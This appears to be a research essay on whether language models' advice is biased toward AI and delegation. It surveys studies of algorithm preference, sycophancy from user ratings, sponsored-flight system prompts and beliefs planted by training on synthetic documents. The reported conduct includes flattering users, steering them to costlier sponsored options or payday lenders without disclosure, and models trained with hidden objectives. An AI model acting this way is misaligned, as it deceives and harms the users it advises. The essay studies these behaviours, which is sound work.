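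| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The remaining difference between the columns is borderline (p = .06), so it could be chance. But models nearly always pass this test, so a bias could have little effect on the results. Choosing between a 90% record and a 50% record is easy, whereas a careful consultant would say the manager's decision is too close to call. A preference for algorithms would matter most when the two records are close, and neither round of the experiment tested that.

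Stated trust moved in the opposite direction. Five of the six newer models gave the human and the algorithm nearly equal trust ratings on average, and GPT-5 rated the algorithm slightly higher. Yet all six rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. This could happen if the models often rated the algorithm slightly higher and less often rated the human much higher, which would fit the paper's observation that the newer models still favoured human experts on subjective tasks.

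When a language model gives advice, its stated trust may matter more than its bets. Bo and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who asks ChatGPT whether to lay off employees in favour of automated tools, and say the opinions in its answer could influence her. Based on their figures, those opinions would have leaned toward her employees in 2024, but more often toward the tools by 2026. Correcting for the bias measured in 2024 would therefore have made the bias worse by 2026.

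The researchers usually didn't specify the "algorithm" in these experiments, and it need not resemble the model answering the question. In the 2024 trust ratings, the models gave an "LLM agent" lower trust ratings than a plain algorithm, and an expert algorithm higher ones. This pattern would be surprising if the models were favouring systems like themselves. Bo and colleagues also warn that "preference" here describes a pattern in generated text and doesn't imply that a model holds preferences. Their results therefore leave open whether the models lean toward algorithms by mistake or because of a motive.

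### Text written by other models

A model can also favour AI when nobody has mentioned AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human-written advertisement to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new advertisement from the list. Both advertisements described the same product, so a model that recommended one over the other was mostly responding to the writing.

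Models often prefer whichever option comes first, so each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers also had to allow for the possibility that the AI-written descriptions were simply better. They asked research assistants to make the same choices without knowing who had written what, and treated only the difference between the models' choices and the people's as evidence of bias. These are the shares of choices that went to the AI-written description:

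| Item | Written by GPT-4: models chose it | Written by GPT-4: people chose it | Written by GPT-3.5: models chose it | Written by GPT-3.5: people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is largest for products, and there is none for films described by GPT-3.5. The product experiment is also the best controlled. The models wrote the film summaries from the title and year alone, so the two summaries of a film may have differed in content as well as style.

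The human baseline comes from only 13 people, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. People's choices are also an uncertain guide to quality, since a model might notice useful details that a hurried reader misses. But the gap for products is 53 points with GPT-4's text and 37 with GPT-3.5's, and people would have to miss a lot of detail to explain gaps that large.

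The models making the choices were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5, all now several generations old. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication on newer models. The nearest later work is on hiring. According to *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a research summary from TRAILS, a US institute for trustworthy AI, Jiannan Xu of the University of Maryland found that models screening job applicants may favour résumés they wrote themselves, even over those written by competing models. This is a preference for a model's own output, not for AI writing in general.

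If current models share the older models' preference, it could affect the advice the claims manager gets even when she asks nothing about AI. Suppose she asks her adviser to compare two proposals, one drafted by a software vendor using a language model and the other written by her own team leader by hand. The adviser could recommend buying the software because it favours the prose of the vendor's proposal, and she would see only the recommendation.

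### From favouring AI to advising delegation

"Models are biased toward AI" can mean at least three things: that they favour AI as a topic, that they favour AI as the one to do the work, or that they advise their principals to delegate too much. None of these implies the others. A model could put AI first in every list of promising careers and still advise a hospital not to replace its nurses with AI. A model could also correctly rate an algorithm as more reliable than a human expert, and so favour AI for the work without advising too much delegation.

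The best-supported claim is that models favour AI as a topic. The evidence covers current models from many developers, and the salary and degree estimates can be checked against recorded answers. However, all of the evidence comes from one research group, and the 11 models learned from much of the same text, so their results are not independent. The direction of the bias seems more certain than its size, because the salary figure depends on the benchmark and the degree figure depends on a few models and on new programmes.

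Evidence that language models prefer AI to people for doing a task is mixed. Models strongly preferred algorithms in the 2024 bets, but newer models showed only a borderline preference on an easy test. The models' stated trust used to clearly favour people and now somewhat favours algorithms. Their preference for AI-written text is indirect evidence, since choosing a product because a model described it well differs from choosing a model to do a job.

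A limited search found no study from 2026 or earlier that compared models' advice to their principals about delegation with a known right answer and showed that the models recommend delegating too much.

The closest evidence goes against the claim that language models favour AI in their advice. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) made seven leading models choose between two strategies in each of a series of management dilemmas. In one dilemma, a firm could automate, replacing human labour with technology to maximise output, or augment, using technology to extend what its existing staff can do. The models consistently chose to augment.

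The researchers then tried to shift ChatGPT's answers by reversing the options, asking for pros and cons or promising a reward. On this dilemma, no change to the prompt reduced the share of biased answers by as much as 2%. Adding details about the firm had more effect across all the dilemmas, but it moved the share by only 11% on average. On this evidence, if a manager asks a current model whether to automate her claims department, it is more likely to advise her to give her claims handlers AI tools instead.

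Romasanta and colleagues see the models' insensitivity to circumstances as the sign of bias, since the same strategy can't suit a startup and a construction company equally well. If they are right, the models probably recommend full automation too rarely for the firms where it would work best. But both options in the dilemma introduced technology, so the models could not advise a firm to leave the work as it was. They could therefore recommend replacing staff too rarely and still recommend giving individual tasks to AI too often. When the researchers let ChatGPT answer the dilemmas freely, it often recommended both options at once.

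One could test for excessive delegation by adapting the betting experiment, in which the task determines the right answer. A model would see the records of a human team and an AI system on the same work, along with the cost of switching, and advise a manager whether to switch from the team to the AI. The records would be close, and each would be the better choice in half of the cases. A model biased toward delegation would wrongly recommend switching more often than it wrongly recommended staying.

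The bias measured in salaries could plausibly carry over to such advice, though nobody has tested this. Suppose an adviser overstated the benefits of automation by the same 7.3% and estimated the costs correctly. It would wrongly recommend every project whose true benefits were between about 93% and 100% of its costs, and it would get the rest right. That would be a small error for most firms, but the manager's decision was already close, and such an adviser would get close decisions wrong.

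## How a developer's choices can bias a model's advice

The studies that found models favouring AI measured the bias but did not trace its source. A developer could cause such a bias in at least four ways. Training the model on text that overstates the merits of AI can give it a false belief. Rewarding answers that users like can give it a habit of favouring AI, and deliberately training it toward that preference might make favouring AI one of its aims. The developer could also give the model instructions that the user doesn't see, in which case the model favours AI because it is following an order.

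### Text that oversells AI

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text and picks up the text's slant along with its facts. Suppose half of all automation projects succeed, and firms write about 80% of their successes but only 20% of their failures. Out of 100 projects, the training text would describe about 40 successes and 10 failures, so a model that learned correctly from this skewed sample would estimate that automation works 80% of the time. If the claims manager's adviser has learned this estimate, it can recommend automation in good faith.

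Trabelsi and colleagues suggest something similar as one possible origin of the bias they measured. They note that public discussion and training data increasingly associate AI with growth and innovation, so models may treat AI as a sign of promise in general. The association could also reinforce itself as models' writing enters later training data, though they tested neither idea. They cite a concurrent paper on where models learn to recommend AI, but it was anonymous and under review, and it doesn't seem to be public yet.

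A developer probably wouldn't intend this bias. The developer chooses the training text, so it is in a sense responsible for the slant, but it could easily overlook how that text portrays automation. The general problem is foreseeable, though, since researchers have long attributed models' social and political biases to training text.

Training text can also bias a model's advice without giving it a false belief. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, studied three series of open models whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training. Before any post-training, one of them, Tulu 3, completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts, but completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. The model had apparently learned both that Chrome is well known and that people giving advice tend to recommend Firefox. Similarly,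 a model could estimate accurately how often automation fails and still recommend it because written advice usually does.

Web access won't necessarily correct either problem. Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 for recommendations in 42 product categories with web search available, and the model never searched.

If training text were the main cause of a bias, the bias should be present before post-training begins. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, checked this for a different bias, favouritism between countries. They took seven fairly small open-weight models from labs in the United States, France and China, and compared each lab's base model, which had only been through pre-training, with its post-trained chat version. The models read short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which had acted more justifiably.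 They also chose which had acted less justifiably, and Bladon and Bent kept only the scenarios where the two answers usually fitted together. They then scored each model's favour toward China:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{China acted more justifiably})}{P(\text{the other country did})}$$

A score of 0 is neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which was not significantly different from neutral, although Bladon and Bent say it had learned mainly from Chinese-language text. The chat version scored +2.91, equivalent to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

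In six of the seven families, post-training moved the score in the direction associated with the developer's country. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved toward it. This count alone is weak evidence, because seven coin tosses would be at least as lopsided one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = .032), but Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

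The Qwen result is good evidence that a model's leanings needn't come from its training text, but it doesn't fully rule out the text as the source. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a bias that their multiple-choice questions don't bring out, and Tulu's preference for Firefox appeared only when the sentence was worded as advice.

### Ratings that reward the welcome answer

The best-documented case of user ratings distorting a model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it was less honest with users in order to please them. It flattered them, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

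OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In the last part of post-training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

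Some invented numbers show how a new signal can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the claims manager asks about automation, and an accuracy signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and an enthusiastic answer 0.5. Users' clicks give the candid answer 0.5 and the enthusiastic one 0.9. If clicks have weight $w$ and accuracy has the rest, the total rewards are

$$\text{candid: } 0.8(1-w)+0.5w \qquad \text{enthusiastic: } 0.5(1-w)+0.9w$$

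The candid answer scores higher overall until $w$ passes 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, training pushes the model toward enthusiasm, even though the candid answer still scores higher on accuracy.

This training changes what the model tends to write but doesn't necessarily change what it believes. Because the reward depends only on the answer, an adviser model could learn to be encouraging about automation while its estimate of the success rate stayed the same. Its estimate could also rise to match its answers. OpenAI's account doesn't show which of these happened in GPT-4o.

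OpenAI didn't want a sycophantic model, since its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. But it had some warning. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, yet OpenAI had no launch test for it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, which was the same sort of evidence that had helped to cause the problem. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

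Research since then suggests that the problem is common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of one of Anthropic's human preference datasets, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also describes a comparison of 17 models, in which this kind of post-training increased sycophancy, while greater size and training for reasoning made models more resistant. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models are more sycophantic when they work as agents (planning, using tools and revising their work in response to feedback) than when they answer once.

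Sycophancy biases a model's advice toward delegation when most of the people who ask already favor delegation. A sycophantic adviser would tell a manager who dislikes AI to keep her staff. But if 70% of managers who ask about automation already want it, an adviser that always agrees will recommend it 70% of the time, even if the evidence supports it in only half the cases.

Usage figures could have a more direct effect. OpenAI says that before launch it gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at, among other things, how much they use it. A model that tells people to hand more of their work to AI might well do better on that measure, so a developer could select for such advice without anyone thinking about it. I've seen no evidence that this has happened.

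Ratings can also change a model's advice on subjects that the raters never considered. Parikh found this effect in direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. The brand that most of 102 models recommended often differed from the brand they gave when simply asked to name one. For running shoes, they named Nike but recommended Brooks. In all three series of open models, direct preference optimisation moved the model toward the brand that the wider group recommended, by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points.

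Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers from the preference data used to train the OLMo 3 models, the preferred answer recommended one of those brands in only three pairs. The effect also extended beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% before post-training, 27% after learning from example answers, and 67% after preference optimisation.

Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the models that judged the training answers. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu 3, and this training moved Tulu 3 by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14) toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends. If Parikh is right, a judge that overrates AI could make the claims manager's adviser overrate it too, even if none of the training examples were about automation, and the developer wouldn't find the cause by reading the data. Parikh didn't test this for AI.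 All three series also come from one lab, and in OLMo 3 7B the model's actual answers changed at a later stage than the probabilities did.

### Training toward a preference on purpose

A developer could deliberately use the same methods, rewarding every answer that recommends its own product or every answer that recommends delegation. Researchers have trained a model to have a hidden objective to test whether auditors could find it, so this is possible in practice.

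What the model would learn is less clear. It might come to overrate automation, recommend it out of habit, or acquire the aim of getting work handed to AI, and all three would earn the reward. As Christiano's comparison with evolution suggests, even a developer's written plan to promote delegation wouldn't determine what the model is trying to do.

Bladon and Bent say they can't tell whether Qwen's preference for China was a deliberate target or a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness or caution, or which part of post-training caused it. Their other tests give some idea of what changed in the model. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. False beliefs about history can't explain its ratings of invented countries, so at least part of the bias was a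 more general association.

They also instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible. On the question of which country had acted more justifiably, this cut the odds in China's favour from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The instruction weakened the bias but did not remove it, so the bias was more than a stock response. But when Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its final choices were split almost evenly, and the preference remained only in the underlying probabilities. A bias that is very strong in a forced choice may therefore have much less effect on the advice a user reads.

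Parikh found a clearer case of models favouring their developer. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other labs' models recommended it in 15% of theirs. Anthropic could have trained its models to do this, or it could be a side effect of teaching a model that it is Claude and describing Claude as helpful. Parikh's data don't distinguish between these explanations. Models don't always favour their developer's products, since Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other labs' models did.

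The same difficulty arises with national preferences. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions about things like hotels, cars and weekend trips. The two American models markedly favoured American brands and places, while the Chinese-made DeepSeek was more balanced. An American company might want that result, but American training text or American raters could produce it just as well.

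### Instructions in the system prompt

The system prompt is text that a developer, or a company building a product on the developer's model, puts before the conversation. Users usually don't see it. It gives the model instructions without changing the trained model itself, so deleting an instruction that causes a bias should remove the bias. Such a bias is also normally intentional, since someone had to write the instruction.

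Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond when such an instruction conflicts with the user's interests. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt that suggested, but didn't require, favouring certain airlines that paid the site a commission. The researchers picked these airlines at random in each trial so that the models' opinions of particular airlines wouldn't affect the result. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between two flights, of which the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

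Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half of the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway. They rarely mentioned the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time.

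Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on two of the original models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and ten open-weight models that had not been in the original group. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, and only three of the 12 exceeded 50%. Part of the difference from the original result may come from how the replies were classified. Both teams used a language model for this, and when Maier and colleagues had a different judge read the same replies, the average for the ten open-weight models rose from 47% to 71%. It seems safe to conclude that many models follow such a suggestion, but not that a majority do so most of the time.

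The models don't appear to be trying to make money for the company. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier and colleagues varied the site's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. A model trying to earn commission should have responded more to the commission rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems instead to follow a suggestion when the user appears able to afford it, though it is an old model and others may behave differently.

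When a system prompt told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to promote payday lenders, both models did so in every trial with a user in financial distress.

Maier and colleagues also tried four short additions to the user's request. The table gives the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight:

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
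| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title attributes the improvement to the table, but that request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open-weight models, giving this rule without a table worked nearly as well, so much of the improvement may come from the rule. The claims manager couldn't easily give the model a similar rule, because she has no criterion as simple as price for deciding whether to automate, and she wouldn't need much advice if she had one.

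A system prompt can also reduce a bias that has another cause. OpenAI first tried to fix the sycophantic GPT-4o by changing its system prompt on the Sunday night, before it restored the older model. Such remedies may be only partial, as with the instruction to Qwen to be neutral. When Maier and colleagues used the system prompt to tell GPT-4o to put the customer first, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell only from 45% to 26%.

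Hidden instructions probably don't explain why models rank AI first in their recommendations. Trabelsi and colleagues suggested that telling models they are AI assistants might contribute to the bias, but the system message in that experiment did not describe the model. A commercial product could still add such a bias. For example, a software vendor might offer insurers an adviser and use its system prompt to suggest the vendor's own automation tools. Judging by the evidence from flights, many models would follow that suggestion without telling the manager. The vendor is arguably a principal too, and the advice may come from serving one principal at the other's expense rather than from an honest error.

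### Commercial incentives and the evidence for delegation

AI developers have a commercial interest in models that advise users to delegate work to AI, since a firm needs to buy AI to automate its claims department. They also increasingly earn money from recommendations. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

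None of this shows that the incentive has biased any model toward delegation. Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves for an imaginary booking site, so their results show how models respond to such instructions, not how often real companies give them. Google has at least as clear an incentive to promote its own browser as any developer has to promote delegation, yet its models recommended Chrome less often than its competitors' models did. Developers also have some reason not to oversell delegation, because a firm that automates badly may cancel its subscription to the model.

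None of the experiments or company accounts described above documents a developer training a model to recommend delegation. Bladon and Bent's method could show whether post-training introduces such a bias. Researchers would run the adapted betting test on a base model and its chat version and check whether only the chat version favors the AI. The test would not show whether anyone intended the bias; that would probably require the developer's own records of what it rewarded and why.

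## The argument that a sincere but biased adviser is still intent-aligned

Suppose the developer's records showed that its training had made the claims manager's adviser overrate automation. That would explain the bias, but someone could still argue that the adviser is intent-aligned. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether an AI is intent-aligned depends on what it is trying to do.
2. An adviser that recommends delegation because it believes delegation will serve its principal is trying to serve its principal.
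3. Where a false belief came from makes no difference to what the believer is trying to do.

If all three are true, an adviser with perfectly good motives could still give advice that leans predictably toward delegation because of how its developer built it. The bias would be a fault in its competence. The conclusion is only that a biased adviser could have good motives, not that every one does, so bias alone doesn't prove misalignment.

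The first premise just restates Christiano's definition, and someone who rejects it, as Dai did, is mostly proposing a different use of the word "alignment". The other two premises are claims about belief that can both be challenged, and they are easiest to accept when the adviser is a person.

### Financial advisers who took their own advice

Many financial advisers charge clients nothing directly and instead earn commissions on the funds they sell. Their clients often end up in expensive funds that do badly, and the usual explanation is a conflict of interest. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested that explanation in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* by looking at how advisers invested their own money.

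Two Canadian firms gave them records of more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013, including the personal accounts of most of the advisers. These advisers had no fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the client's interests first, and they could recommend funds from any company. If they knew that the funds they sold were poor, they should have bought something else for themselves. They bought much the same things:

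| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost of funds | 2.35% | 2.44% |
| Share of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of funds bought, by past year's return | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| Turnover in non-retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |

The costs are the published figures, and the other rows come from an earlier version that Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) circulated under the same title. Passive funds track a market index cheaply, whereas active funds pay managers to pick investments. After costs, advisers and clients both earned about 3% a year less than comparable passive investments. On the average client's account of C$55,300, that is about C$1,660 a year. Even counting the commissions they received on their own purchases, the advisers did about as well as their clients.

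The similarity could have been a sales technique, since an adviser who owns a fund can tell his clients so, but several results in the working paper count against this. More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the period, and nearly 90% of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. They no longer had clients to impress, but they kept buying actively managed funds with high past returns, and these funds were as expensive as before relative to others of the same type. They also traded more often than they had while advising.

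The funds that only the advisers bought were more expensive and riskier than the ones they chose for clients, whereas an adviser who bought bad funds for show would be expected to keep some better ones for himself. The average adviser would have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying his clients' portfolios. Advisers with the most money of their own at stake, relative to their clients', also invested more like their clients than other advisers did, even though they had the most to lose by buying bad funds for show.

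Linnainmaa and colleagues concluded that many of these advisers were "misguided rather than conflicted". These advisers believed, despite the evidence, that active funds beat passive ones, and they invested their own money and their clients' money accordingly. Banning commissions wouldn't change their advice. That would require changing their beliefs, which is the remedy for a fault of competence.

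The method can also produce the opposite result. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research by Levitt and Syverson which found that American estate agents leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sell them at higher prices. The agents evidently knew that waiting brought higher prices but did not advise their clients to wait.

The case for mistaken belief is strong for the average adviser but not for every adviser. The correlation between advisers' own trading habits and those of their clients ranged from 0.12 to 0.31, depending on the habit, which leaves much of the variation in clients' habits unexplained. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier draft, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. Previtero disclosed that five financial institutions had provided data and C$55,000 in research support to his university.

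The study's finding also falls short of what the argument requires. The second premise is about an adviser that recommends delegation *because* it believes delegation will help, and a sincere belief is necessary for that but not sufficient. A financial adviser can sincerely believe in a fund and still recommend it for the commission, in which case he would keep recommending it if he stopped believing in it. Because his belief and his income both favour the fund, his behaviour doesn't show which one motivates him.

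### Whether a language model believes anything

A financial adviser clearly has beliefs, but it's less clear that a language model does. If the model has no beliefs, a belief can't be the reason it recommends delegation.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give an account on which capable models have beliefs, at least for practical purposes. They start from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. They don't endorse this view as the truth about belief, but they did check whether models meet its standard.

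They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment will come out. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked the model to make a decision that depended on it. They then supposed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

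$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\beta$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and $\alpha$ sets how strong the belief has to be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer.

If a model has a belief in this sense, its answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has kidney disease. If it is told to treat missing a case as $r$ times as bad as a needless test, it should order the test whenever the chance of disease is above $1/(r+1)$. It should therefore test when $r=4$, which sets the threshold at 20%, but not when $r=2$, which sets it at 33%.

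The most capable models gave answers that were consistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from a model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, and also did the reverse. When two cases had different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions changed more when the same choice was reworded, for example as a bet. For the most capable models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

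Research on models' internal states also offers some evidence that they have beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), sets out conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that large models meet these conditions to varying degrees. Their internal states distinguish true statements from false ones, and altering those states changes the models' behavior, but the states are only moderately coherent.

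Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that language models, given their structure, can't have beliefs on several common views of what belief is. These views hold that belief is subject to a norm, usually that one should believe only what is true. The norm separates believing that it will rain from imagining it, since only the belief violates the norm if the day stays dry. Some philosophers think this norm is merely part of the concept of belief, and others think it really binds believers. Flowerman argues that her conclusion follows on either view.

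Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) had reached a similar verdict about the bare model, which predicts sequences of words and cannot use the concepts of truth and falsehood as people do. He thought it made more sense to ask whether the larger system built around a model has beliefs, and Shanahan (2024) later clarified that his point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. Herrmann and Levinstein replied that a system can track the truth as a means to some other end. For example, a model that predicts text about medicine will do better if it represents which treatments work. This is a good reply to the claim that predicting words leaves no room for belief, but it doesn't answer Hernandez Flowerman, because a system could track the truth without being subject to any norm.

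But her conclusion would not help anyone who wants to call the adviser's bias a fault of motivation. She argues that on these views models can't have intentions either. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) also denies that models can plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. An adviser with no intentions isn't trying to serve the manager or to promote automation, so it would be neither aligned nor misaligned.

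Anyone who still wants to ask the question has to use a thinner notion of trying, on which a system tries to do something if it behaves as though it had that aim. They can use an equally thin notion of belief, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the most capable models have beliefs in that sense. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the findings are evidence of belief. But the second premise needs only the thin notion of belief, as long as the conclusion uses "trying" in the same thin sense.

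Even in that sense, a model's belief may be less settled than a person's. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came first. The adviser's reasoning might therefore lead it to believe in automation in one conversation and not in the next. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, also found that users can push models into abandoning or suspending even their most basic commitments, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, by appealing to friendship or to general doubts about knowledge. Newer models resisted for longer. The researchers took this as evidence that those commitments are not core beliefs, but not as evidence that models lack beliefs. The argument can survive this finding because a view about how often automation works is an ordinary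 belief, which people also revise easily. But the argument applies to the adviser only while the belief is guiding its advice.

### Beliefs that someone planted for profit

Suppose a drug company shows a doctor only the trials in which its drug worked, and she prescribes the drug to a patient who would have done better on an older one. She is trying to cure the patient and has made an honest error. If nobody had selected the trials and she had happened to read an unlucky sample, she would have held the same belief and done the same things for the patient. This is the argument for the third premise, that changing only where a belief came from does not change what the believer is trying to do.

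Developers can plant beliefs in models too. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* to test whether planted beliefs behave like ordinary ones. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took some falsehood for granted. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and as many ordinary web pages. One of the 24 falsehoods was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

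The trained models repeated the falsehoods and also used them in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates several steps removed, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Most of the planted beliefs persisted when the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and also through a four-turn debate with another model. The models' internal states represented these beliefs much as they represented true statements. The exceptions were falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, which were more fragile and were represented differently from true statements.

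A claim like "automation projects usually succeed" doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so a developer could probably plant it by the same method, though Slocum and colleagues didn't test that claim. A model with this belief would be in the doctor's position. It would recommend automation to the manager because it expected a good result, which is also why the trained Llama would set an oven to 450°F.

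One might object that the doctor's error isn't accidental. She believes in the drug because the company profits from her belief, and the company would have shown her other trials if those had led to more sales. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise a similar possibility about financial advice. A firm that profits from costly funds doesn't need dishonest staff if it can hire people who already believe in such funds and will give "sincere, but expensive, advice". The researchers don't think this happened in their sample. The advisers were franchisees, the firms checked only their licences, and they had invested in much the same way before they started advising.

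That makes the study weaker support for the third premise than for the second. The people it covered already held their mistaken beliefs when they took the job. A model's developer chooses or allows everything that goes into the model, so it has far more opportunity to instill a profitable belief than those firms had.

But the objection doesn't show that the doctor is insincere, because her conduct and the drug company's should be judged separately. She sincerely believed something false, and the company knowingly misled her to get what it wanted. Similarly, if a developer knowingly planted a false belief in the adviser to sell more automation, the adviser's error would still be honest despite the developer's dishonesty. Calling the adviser intent-aligned therefore doesn't excuse the developer.

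The manager may find this unsatisfying, since the adviser's sincerity does not make her any better off. She could reasonably say that she is using the developer's product, and that the developer and the model together are steering her toward automation. As in Dai's example of the well-meaning imitation connected to a dangerous machine, whether the system counts as intent-aligned depends on how much of it one judges. Christiano's definition is about the AI, which favours judging the model alone. On that reading, an adviser can be intent-aligned and still be a reliable tool for someone who doesn't care about the manager's interests.

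The third premise also concerns only beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' models defended the planted falsehoods in debate and tried to persuade their opponent. People defend true beliefs in the same way, so this isn't a sign of bad faith. But if a developer trained a model to stay optimistic about automation whatever the evidence, it would be harder to say that the model had merely acquired a false belief.

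### How far the argument covers each cause

The argument is strongest when skewed training text gives the adviser a false belief. For example, the adviser may wrongly think automation works 80% of the time because firms mostly write about their successes, and recommend automation for that reason. Slocum and colleagues showed that training on documents can produce beliefs that broadly guide a model's behaviour, and here the belief could form without anyone planting it. But the argument doesn't apply to an adviser that recommends automation only because written advice tends to, since it isn't acting on a belief that automation will help.

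Ratings are a more doubtful case, because they can change what the adviser says without changing what it believes. If they also raised its estimate of how often automation works, it would be as sincere as an adviser that learned from skewed text. Otherwise, its own estimate wouldn't support what it tells the manager, and the defense that it believes what it recommends would fail.

An adviser may habitually praise automation without having a competing aim. The habit could be a flaw in how the adviser carries out a sincere attempt to help, just as a man who has moved house may turn toward his old street on the way home without trying to go there. But this defense requires a separate argument about habits, since the sincerity argument works only for mistaken beliefs.

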